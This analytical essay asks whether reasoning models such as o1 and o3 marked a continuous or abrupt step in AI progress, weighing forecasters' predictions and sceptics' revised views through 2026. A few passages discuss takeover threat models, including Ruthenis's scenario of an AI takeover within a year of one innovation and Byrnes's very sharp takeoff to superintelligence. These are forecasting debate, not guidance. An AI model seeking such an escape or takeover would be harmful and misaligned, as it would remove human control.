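### The case for calling reasoning models continuous

One participant in a forum discussion about future breakthroughs stated the gradual view most directly, calling reasoning models "arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of the last 1.5 years" and adding that the breakthrough "seems very continuous". They noted that OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, some ten months before o1-preview. They also argued that progress is smoother because companies test new ideas on small models before using them in large training runs. They accepted that this can also make progress jumpier, because companies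 only do large runs every so often.

This fits the record of weak precursors, but it mostly describes what people inside the companies saw. Willison (2025) quotes Noam Brown as saying that laboratory staff usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else. A method can therefore improve steadily in private and still reach the public all at once.

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt suggested how large a jump would have to be to trouble someone who expects gradual progress. While discussing *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, he set the threshold for a huge jump at two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). He gave about a 10% chance to a sudden advance of that size before AI can fully automate AI research.

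A 400-fold increase over two years is 20-fold a year. The central estimate for reasoning training was that it matched about ten times more pretraining compute:

log(10) ÷ log(20) ≈ 0.77 years, or about nine months

A factor of 100, the top of the estimated range, comes to about a year and a half. By this standard, reasoning models were a large advance but not a huge jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a similar result, with o1 between 1.1 and 1.6 years ahead on the main baselines. But using the slow period after GPT-4 as the baseline would put o1 nearly four years ahead, well over Greenblatt's threshold.

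The participant who called reasoning models continuous saw no break in 2024 but gave roughly even odds to some kind of break in the future. They gave about 10% to a breakthrough that takes AI from well below very powerful to very powerful within a month or so. They gave about another 40% to very powerful AI arriving while a method less than a year old is briefly speeding up progress substantially.

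### A new method on an old trend

Both sides agree that reasoning training was a new method. Thane Ruthenis, who expects language models to fall short of human-level AI, guessed at why a change of method might not show up on the performance curve. He suggested that a new approach usually starts out promising in theory but bad in practice. People tinker with it, and it goes on sale as soon as it is slightly better than the best version of the old approach. Buyers therefore see performance rise steadily even though they have switched to a product that works differently.

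Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) describes a future in which a single innovation in the 2030s leads to an AI takeover within a year. A critic replied that this would require progress to speed up enormously. If little happens for eight years and the next year brings as much progress as all the time before it, the pace has to rise about eightfold. When the Transformer replaced an older network design for language, the pace changed by less than a factor of two. The critic thought a new design would more likely overtake the Transformer within a few years and then speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

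With reasoning models, the pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by a factor of 1.85 in one analysis and about 2.3 in another. These figures are at or slightly above the top of the critic's guessed range and far below eight. The comparison is loose because the critic was discussing new network designs, not training methods. But it suggests that a moderate believer in continuity would expect an important new method to roughly double the pace.

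Greenblatt and Byrnes had a similar disagreement about an earlier change. Around 2019, some of the most impressive AI systems were game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning alone, such as DeepMind's MuZero. A few years later, attention had mostly moved to language models. Byrnes considers the two kinds of system wildly different and was baffled to hear the change described as continuous. Greenblatt replied that it caused no large break in test scores or similar measures, and that things can differ in important ways even when progress between them is continuous. A third person suggested that they stop using the word "continuous", and Greenblatt agreed that this can help.

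The suggestion also makes sense for reasoning models. Byrnes cares about method because a new kind of AI may need new safety techniques, even if its test scores exactly follow the old trend. Greenblatt's claim is about scores, so neither man's point refutes the other's.

### The case for a break

People who stress discontinuity conclude from reasoning models that a new method changed the pace of progress, that earlier trend lines did not show when it would come, and that a bigger change could arrive the same way.

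The first lesson is largely right, although the pace probably began to rise before o1-preview. The second needs qualifying, because although trend lines in 2023 didn't show o1 coming, people who followed the research did foresee the general approach. Some also quickly saw where it was heading. Ten months before the gold, a trader on the Olympiad market took OpenAI's post on o1 as a sign that language models could win at competition mathematics without special training, just by thinking longer on hard problems.

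One commenter made the change sound much more abrupt, writing that the best language models "barely reasoned" until December 2024 and won Olympiad gold eight months later. This dates the start of the change too late, because o1-preview came out in September 2024 and language models had been improving at school mathematics since 2021.

The third lesson rests on the advantages that current models already have over people. They know far more than any person and read and write far faster. If they lack one ingredient of human-level intelligence, such as the ability to keep learning from experience, then the first AI with that ingredient would have all the existing advantages from the start. Even as a crude first version of a new method, it might be more capable than any person or any other AI.

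Reasoning training worked a little like this, because an extra stage of training that took little compute brought out ability that base models already had. But it produced a jump of about a year's worth of progress and did not take models past human ability. The argument therefore requires the next missing ingredient to matter much more than this one did, and the 2024 results give no evidence either way.

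The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has put a number on the possibility. He suggested roughly an 8% chance each year of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman programmers within a year or two, once developers had scaled it up. Over five years, that comes to:

1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%

Yudkowsky guessed in a TED talk that superintelligence would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". Ho and Berg estimate that reasoning training may have helped more than the Transformer, at least on some tests. If so, it would count as one of those breakthroughs. But Yudkowsky's range starts at zero, so he had not claimed that any were needed.

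Yudkowsky has also accepted that smooth progress can be evidence against his view. When Richard Ngo asked him in 2021 whether GPT-3's abilities supported Christiano, he answered that they were "some evidence" for a viewpoint close to Christiano's (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). If the gradual growth of GPT-3's abilities was slight evidence for Christiano's view, then the modest size of the 2024 jump should be too, and the faster pace afterwards should be slight evidence for Yudkowsky's.

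Not everyone who was struck by o1 moved towards either camp. One participant in the dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* came to expect powerful AI sooner, because they took o1's release as a sign that leading laboratories can find something new when existing methods yield diminishing returns. This reasoning resembles Christiano's argument that well-funded companies keep progress going, but the participant's conclusion was about when powerful AI will arrive, not how abruptly.

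### Do language models tell us anything about what comes next?

Byrnes does not think the argument about o1 is relevant. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, with or without reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. He expects a different kind of AI, built on the principles of the human brain, to reach it, probably in 5 to 25 years. He calls today's curves relating compute to performance "irrelevant" to that method, and he thinks training a human-level system with it might take a single gaming graphics card.

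He expects a very sharp takeoff. He thinks that once the new method does anything impressive that language models can't, another 0 to 30 person-years of research will take it to superintelligence. He expects the method to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years or less.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also argues that people can take a long time to find an important idea, citing the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproven when he wrote, after more than a century and despite a million-dollar prize. He expects language models to help researchers find the new method, but only as a tool like a search engine.

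In the comments, Greenblatt applies to the new method Christiano's old argument that somebody will have a worse version before anyone has a complete one. He says developers will probably combine the method with language models, so its early gains will blend into existing trends. He also says it will work on huge clusters of chips well over a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

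Byrnes answers that a worse version may exist for some time while doing only what language models can already do, so nobody outside the field would notice it until it was nearly finished. Another commenter compares this to copying a steam engine piece by piece, where the copy may do nothing until the last part is in place.

The two also draw different lessons from Go. Byrnes says it took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to make it strongly superhuman. Greenblatt estimates that the second step took 30 to 300 times more compute. Byrnes also compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt replies that language models would then be doing a substantial share of human work before the new method overtakes them, which doesn't match the unprepared world Byrnes describes.

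Reasoning models followed Greenblatt's pattern closely. Developers added a new kind of training to existing language models, weak versions came first, and the gains merged with earlier progress. But this is only one case. Byrnes can fairly object that reasoning models were bound to fit the pattern because reasoning training needs a language model to start from, while his brain-like AI would start from scratch.

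### What would have counted against each side?

The table lists results that would have counted against each person, whether or not they described them as tests.

| Person | Result that would count against them | When they said so | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | An AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | It did, without solving the hardest problem |
| Yudkowsky | World output doubles within four years, before any takeover | 2022 | Undecided |
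| Greenblatt | A sudden advance worth two years of progress | 2025, after o1 | Below the threshold on most baselines |
| Ruthenis | Reasoning training helps well beyond easily checked tasks | 2025, after o1 | Mixed evidence |
| Byrnes | Language models reach superintelligence | 2025, after o1 | Undecided |

Only Christiano and Yudkowsky committed themselves before 2024, and neither commitment was about a new training method, so o1 could not have refuted either of them on their own stated terms. A result five years ahead of the trend on a broad measure would clearly have undermined the continuity view, but nobody who held it had said beforehand which measure or how many years would count. If o1 had been exactly on the trend, people who expect a break would have lost a good example but kept their view.

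Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for better tests. Yudkowsky named three developments that he thought more likely if Christiano was right: the world economy doubling over four years before the world ends, ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and a single training run costing $10 trillion. Christiano accepted the first but didn't expect the other two. He offered a bet on economic growth that Yudkowsky would win if, for example, output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, but admitted that Yudkowsky would collect only when the end of the world was already close. He also suggested betting on milder events, such as a training run costing $1 billion, but doubted that the results would weaken either view more than modestly.

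Investment is a weaker test of this kind, and the result favours Christiano. Greenblatt argues that gradual takeoff predicts enormous spending on AI before it becomes transformative, whereas the idea of a small team suddenly building superintelligence predicts nothing about spending. He thinks the spending that followed favours gradual progress by about two to one. Another forum participant, after rereading part of the 2021 debate, also thought Christiano looked mildly better, because he had expected larger revenues and a smoother rise in coding ability. Taken at face value, Greenblatt's factor of two cancels the one bit of evidence that Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad, though the comparison is rough because the two results test different claims.

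Ruthenis made the most specific predictions about reasoning models. He wrote that the training would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification" and that models would fail on tasks unlike those they had practised. OpenAI's Olympiad proofs are somewhat contrary evidence, since experts need hours to grade them, but the lack of any speed-up on WeirdML V2 supports him. His FrontierMath forecast was harder to get wrong, because he mostly expected AI to beat the benchmark by the end of 2025 but allowed that it might take years.

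Byrnes also made a more concrete prediction. He expects that language models will never found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. If a model did this, it would be strong evidence against him, but failures would take much longer to interpret because his critics can always say that the next model will manage it. He wrote in 2025 that we would find out "quite soon" whether language models can reach superintelligence, but he set no date by which he would claim to have been right.

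## How did sceptics of language models change their views?

Several well-known critics had argued for years that language models could not really reason, so o1 and o3 tested their claims more directly than they tested the forecasts of Christiano or Yudkowsky. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, revised his views the most, and Yann LeCun the least. Gary Marcus, Subbarao Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell accepted that performance had improved but disagreed about what the improvement meant.

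### Chollet and o3

Chollet thought of a language model as a huge store of small programs, with a prompt working like a search query that retrieves one for the model to run on the input. In February 2024, he called language models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset", in a remark Willison collected on his blog. He thought they could be very useful on familiar tasks but lacked fluid intelligence, the ability to handle a task unlike anything they had seen.

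Chollet also said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, a remark repeated by Afifi-Sabet (2026) in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He complained that leading companies had stopped publishing their best research and that language models were drawing attention away from other ideas.

That December, Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" in his analysis for ARC Prize. He argued that adapting to a new task takes a stock of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a new program. He wrote that earlier language models had plenty of functions but couldn't recombine them, and that "the o series of models fixes that".

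Chollet guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, much as AlphaZero searches through moves, while another model evaluates how promising each one is. On this account, each chain of thought is a program in ordinary language. He saw two weaknesses compared with the program search he had long recommended. o3 can't run these programs and check the results directly against the task, and it can't learn to write them on its own, because it depends on chains of thought labelled by experts.

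After o3, which Chollet called a new kind of system, one of his two earlier claims about language models held up better than the other. He had argued that a model that answers straight away can't adapt to unfamiliar tasks, however large it is. o3 doesn't contradict that, and GPT-4.5 later supported it by scoring only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. He had also argued that work on language models was a detour on the way to AGI. o3 counts against that claim, because OpenAI made it by giving a language model further training.

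Chollet had recommended program search guided by deep learning before o3 existed, so the new category wasn't simply an excuse. But his account of how o3 works has held up less well, because R1-Zero learned to reason without expert-labelled chains of thought or a search guided by a second model. o3 may still have worked differently from R1, which scored only about 16% on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet's statement that o3 "proves that architecture is everything" is harder to defend, because R1 has the same network design as its base model and improved on it through training and longer answers.

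By 2026, even the first claim looked weaker. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup with its reasoning setting at "none". The model could keep notes between turns, so it wasn't quite answering immediately, but it scored far higher than any reasoning model had six months earlier.

In January 2025, Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows only "non-zero fluid intelligence" and gives little information about how close a system is to human intelligence. ARC Prize had said throughout 2024 that passing the test would not mean AGI, which counts against any charge that he was moving the goalposts. Chollet also proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

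Chollet's timeline for AGI shortened too. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) describes him as having a reputation as "a bit of an AI bear", but that year he put AGI only about five years away. He later gave the early 2030s, nearly the same date. He still did not expect larger pretraining runs to produce AGI, and wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". His laboratory, Ndea, is trying to combine neural networks with a search over executable programs, and to save useful pieces of each solution in a growing library.

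When critics called ARC-AGI-3 unfair in March 2026, Chollet replied that models did well only when people built elaborate prompts and software around them. In eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, he argues that the human intelligence is in this scaffolding. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score that September fits this argument poorly, because OpenAI's setup contained nothing about the games.

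In a separate test where it could run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own search programs and planners. For a maze with guards, it built a navigation program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is close to the executable program search that Chollet had said o3 lacked.

Chollet said after these results that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). A forum commenter, intenex, quotes his February 2026 forecast that ARC-AGI-3 would last about one year. About seven months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the benchmark in OpenAI's setup. It did not do so in the standard setup, where his forecast could still be about right. His ARC Prize co-founder, Mike Knoop, wrote that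 "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

### Marcus and Kambhampati: the criticism met by a different design

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks would stay unreliable unless developers combined them with symbols and explicit rules. o3 did not change his mind, and he objected that OpenAI had trained it on ARC's public puzzles. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten difficult tasks, including writing a Pulitzer-level book and following the plot of a new film. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to be worthwhile.

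Marcus (2026) was more impressed by GPT-6 Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he wrote that reports suggested "a genuine advance", and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the model creates and manipulates symbolic models of the games it plays. ARC Prize had published examples of the model's notes, which record positions, rules and planned moves in a code-like shorthand.

The notes support Marcus's view that symbols are useful for this kind of problem, but not the stronger view that developers must build symbolic machinery into the system, because a language model invented this shorthand as it played. Marcus says that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works or how robust the ability is. He expects the system to do best where answers are easy to check and to have many problems with open-ended work. As far as he knew in September 2026, no AI had done any of the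 ten tasks in the bet.

Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued more specifically that language models can't plan, and that they should suggest plans for other software to check. One of his group's tests asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks. A disguised version keeps the logic but replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones, so a model can't rely on having seen similar problems.

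Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1-preview within weeks of its release, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* It solved 97.8% of the standard problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. On the disguised version, where no earlier model had reached 5%, it solved 52.8%. They called this "a quantum improvement" but noted that its score fell to about 24% on undisguised problems that needed 20 to 40 moves. A conventional planning program solved all the standard problems in a fraction of a second each.

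They also called o1 a "large reasoning model" to distinguish it from a language model. As with Chollet, this protects the earlier claim about language models while accepting that the new system does much of what they could not. Kambhampati has some justification, because reasoning training relies on the kind of external checker he had recommended. But o1 doesn't need a checker once it is trained, so his advice to always pair a language model with one became less important for ordinary problems, though it stayed relevant for long ones.

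In 2025 his group shifted from studying whether the models solve problems to studying what their chains of thought mean. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mazes and the search steps that solve them. Models trained instead with steps from unrelated mazes did about as well. This suggests that a chain of thought can improve answers without describing how the model reached them. The result is weaker evidence about large reasoning models, which learn from a much wider range of problems.

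### LeCun and Mitchell: the critics who held firm

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, had the most mathematical objection. If each token that a language model writes has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has less than a 0.01% chance. LeCun concluded that models of this kind were doomed to fail on long answers and needed a major redesign.

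Reasoning models are strong evidence against this argument, since they do better on hard problems when they write more. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Training rewarded models for noticing mistakes and trying again, so the second assumption is false for them. LeCun could reply that the formula still applies to errors the model doesn't notice, but then it no longer shows that long answers must fail.

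In an earlier example, from 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this before o1 was released.

LeCun did not change direction. In March 2025, he said he was no longer very interested in language models and called their way of reasoning simplistic. He thinks a system should plan using an internal model of the world, and that it can't learn a good one from text alone. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing such systems. This part of his position doesn't depend on the formula, and good results in mathematics provide little evidence for or against it.

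Mitchell, who studies analogy and abstraction at the Santa Fe Institute, has mostly asked whether models succeed for the right reasons. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V on Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev gave GPT-4 easy ARC-style puzzles. GPT-4 solved 33% of them, while people solved 91%.

Two years later, she and her colleagues tested reasoning models on the same puzzles in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). With the grids as text, some models now matched or beat people's accuracy. But the rules the models gave for their answers matched the intended rules much less often than people's did, and often relied on surface features of the grids. With the grids as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but their stated rules were often better than their accuracy suggested.

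Mitchell's earlier test results went out of date, but her question remained open. It is a reasonable one, because a model that relies on surface features may fail when those features change. But Stechly and colleagues' results suggest caution here too, because the rule a model states may not be the one it used.

### Apple's puzzles

The most widely discussed sceptical study came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could control:

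- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
- **Checker jumping:** swap two rows of coloured pieces.
- **River crossing:** get pairs of people across a river in a small boat, without leaving anyone in forbidden company.
- **Blocks world:** rearrange stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 with versions that did not reason at length. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better with fewer tokens. On moderately hard ones, reasoning helped. Beyond some level of difficulty, both kinds of model failed completely. As the reasoning models approached that level, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

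Critics responded within days. The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author beside Alex Lawsen, who later said he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Two of its objections were still serious. First, Apple had asked models to write out every move, and the shortest solution for N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. At roughly ten tokens a move, 15 discs would take about 330,000 tokens, five times the limit of 64,000. Second, the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution when the boat holds only three, yet Apple had marked models wrong for not solving them.

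Neither objection explains all the failures. Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which is well within the limit, but the models still failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disc version, which takes 31 moves, but failed at river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few larger river-crossing puzzles in training.

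The word "collapse" can also mislead. Suppose a model gets each move right with a fixed probability and can't correct mistakes. The table shows its chance of solving the whole Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
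| 15 | 32,767 | About 0 | About 0 | 4% |

A model that is 99% reliable on each move seems to fail suddenly between seven and ten discs, although its ability doesn't change. LeCun's formula applies here too, and fits better because one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. But it can't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong so early in the river-crossing puzzle.

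Later tests supported parts of both sides. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) found that models easily solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable ones, but still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could answer a few moves at a time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) then solved the 20-disc version, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked a small language model for one move at a time and used voting to remove errors. This shows how reliable a system can be when people divide up the work, but the solution did not come from one model writing a single chain of thought.

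Models can also write a short program that prints all the moves, as Lawsen's reply showed for 15 discs. Tower of Hanoi is a textbook programming exercise, so this may be little more than recall. GPT-6 Astra's game-specific programs are better evidence, because the model had to discover the rules of each unfamiliar game before it could write a program for it.

### Timelines shortened, lengthened and shortened again

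Early in 2025, reasoning models made many people expect AGI sooner. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls that Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis thought it was probably three to five years away. The popular scenario *AI 2027* described AI research becoming fully automated in 2027, though its authors expected superhuman programmers to arrive about a year and a half later than they do in the story.

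Not everyone shared the enthusiasm. The Obsolete Newsletter notes that the day after OpenAI announced o3, headlines in the *New York Times*, *Wired*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg suggested that AI progress was slowing down.

By the end of 2025, earlier expectations of rapid progress had weakened. During the year, the forecast for strong AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved from July 2031 to November 2033, so the expected wait grew from about six and a half years to nearly eight.

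The main reason Wiblin gives is that the gains from reasoning training carried over to other tasks less than people had hoped. Earlier training in following instructions had carried over remarkably well to new kinds of request, so it was plausible that training on mathematics and code would improve performance on everything else. But the new models did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had removed one possible route to very rapid progress.

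The other reasons included the cost of longer answers, the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, and the lack of continual learning, meaning that models don't accumulate skills on the job as a new employee does. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, had made this last problem central to his case for longer timelines. *AI 2027* also added one to two years to its forecast after allowing for improvements becoming harder to find.

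*Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025) argued in September that progress had not slowed and that people were reading too much into a disappointing release. Ruthenis replied that rapid progress was "indisputable", but that he was more sure than ever that language models would not scale to AGI.

Wiblin recorded his explanation in January 2026, just as the mood was changing again. Six months later, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he called it perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". Programmers had found that agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 could complete substantial projects alone. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had called agents "slop" in October 2025, but two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

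Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. He thinks long tasks became worth delegating because the chance of an error at each step fell far enough. As with Tower of Hanoi, a small gain in reliability at each step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success.

Wiblin shortened his timeline for fully automated AI research by about a year. In January, he thought it would begin to look plausible in 2029 or 2030, and by July he thought 2028 was plausible. He also largely withdrew his argument about the cost of longer answers, after the analysis of METR's data that put AI costs at about 3% of human costs. He remained unimpressed by AI's performance on messy work. An AI manager at a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook, and the café went from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

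AI's results in mathematics changed some people's views but not others'. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but this did not change Wiblin's timeline, because he already expected AI to excel where feedback is automatic. A forecaster at Planned Obsolescence (*Hurtling through 2026*) had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, the forecaster decided that the prediction had failed, but found the case less clear on a closer look.

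Patel changed his mind in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress may not carry over to AI research because, as Wiblin argues, mathematics offers unusually clear feedback, though many AI experiments also produce a measurable result.

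### What a sceptic's surprise can measure

The ECI rose at a roughly constant rate throughout this period, although these changes of mind would suggest that progress sped up in early 2025, slowed later that year and sped up again in 2026. Wiblin notes that GPT-5, which many people took as a sign of failure, was right on the existing trend. The swings in opinion came mostly from what people expected and which tasks they noticed.

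How surprising a result is depends on what people expected. If a score rises by 20 points, someone who expected a gain of 2 will call it a leap, while someone who expected 18 will hardly notice. o3 astonished Chollet, but Noam Brown had been working towards that kind of result since 2023, so their reactions can't both measure the size of the jump.

Many sceptics had also said that language models could not do certain things at all. Even steady improvement can refute such a claim suddenly, because the claim looks sound until a model passes the level people count as success. On Kambhampati's disguised planning problems, for example, models scored under 5%, which looked like inability, until one scored 52.8%. Those scores alone don't show whether the underlying ability had grown suddenly.

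For more than four years, Chollet had correctly expected larger language models to do badly on his puzzles, so his surprise when o3 did well deserves more weight than most. It is decent evidence that reasoning training did something pretraining had not. It is weaker evidence about whether progress as a whole departed from its trend, because his expectation was about one kind of ability, and the specialised contest entries had been improving at it all along.
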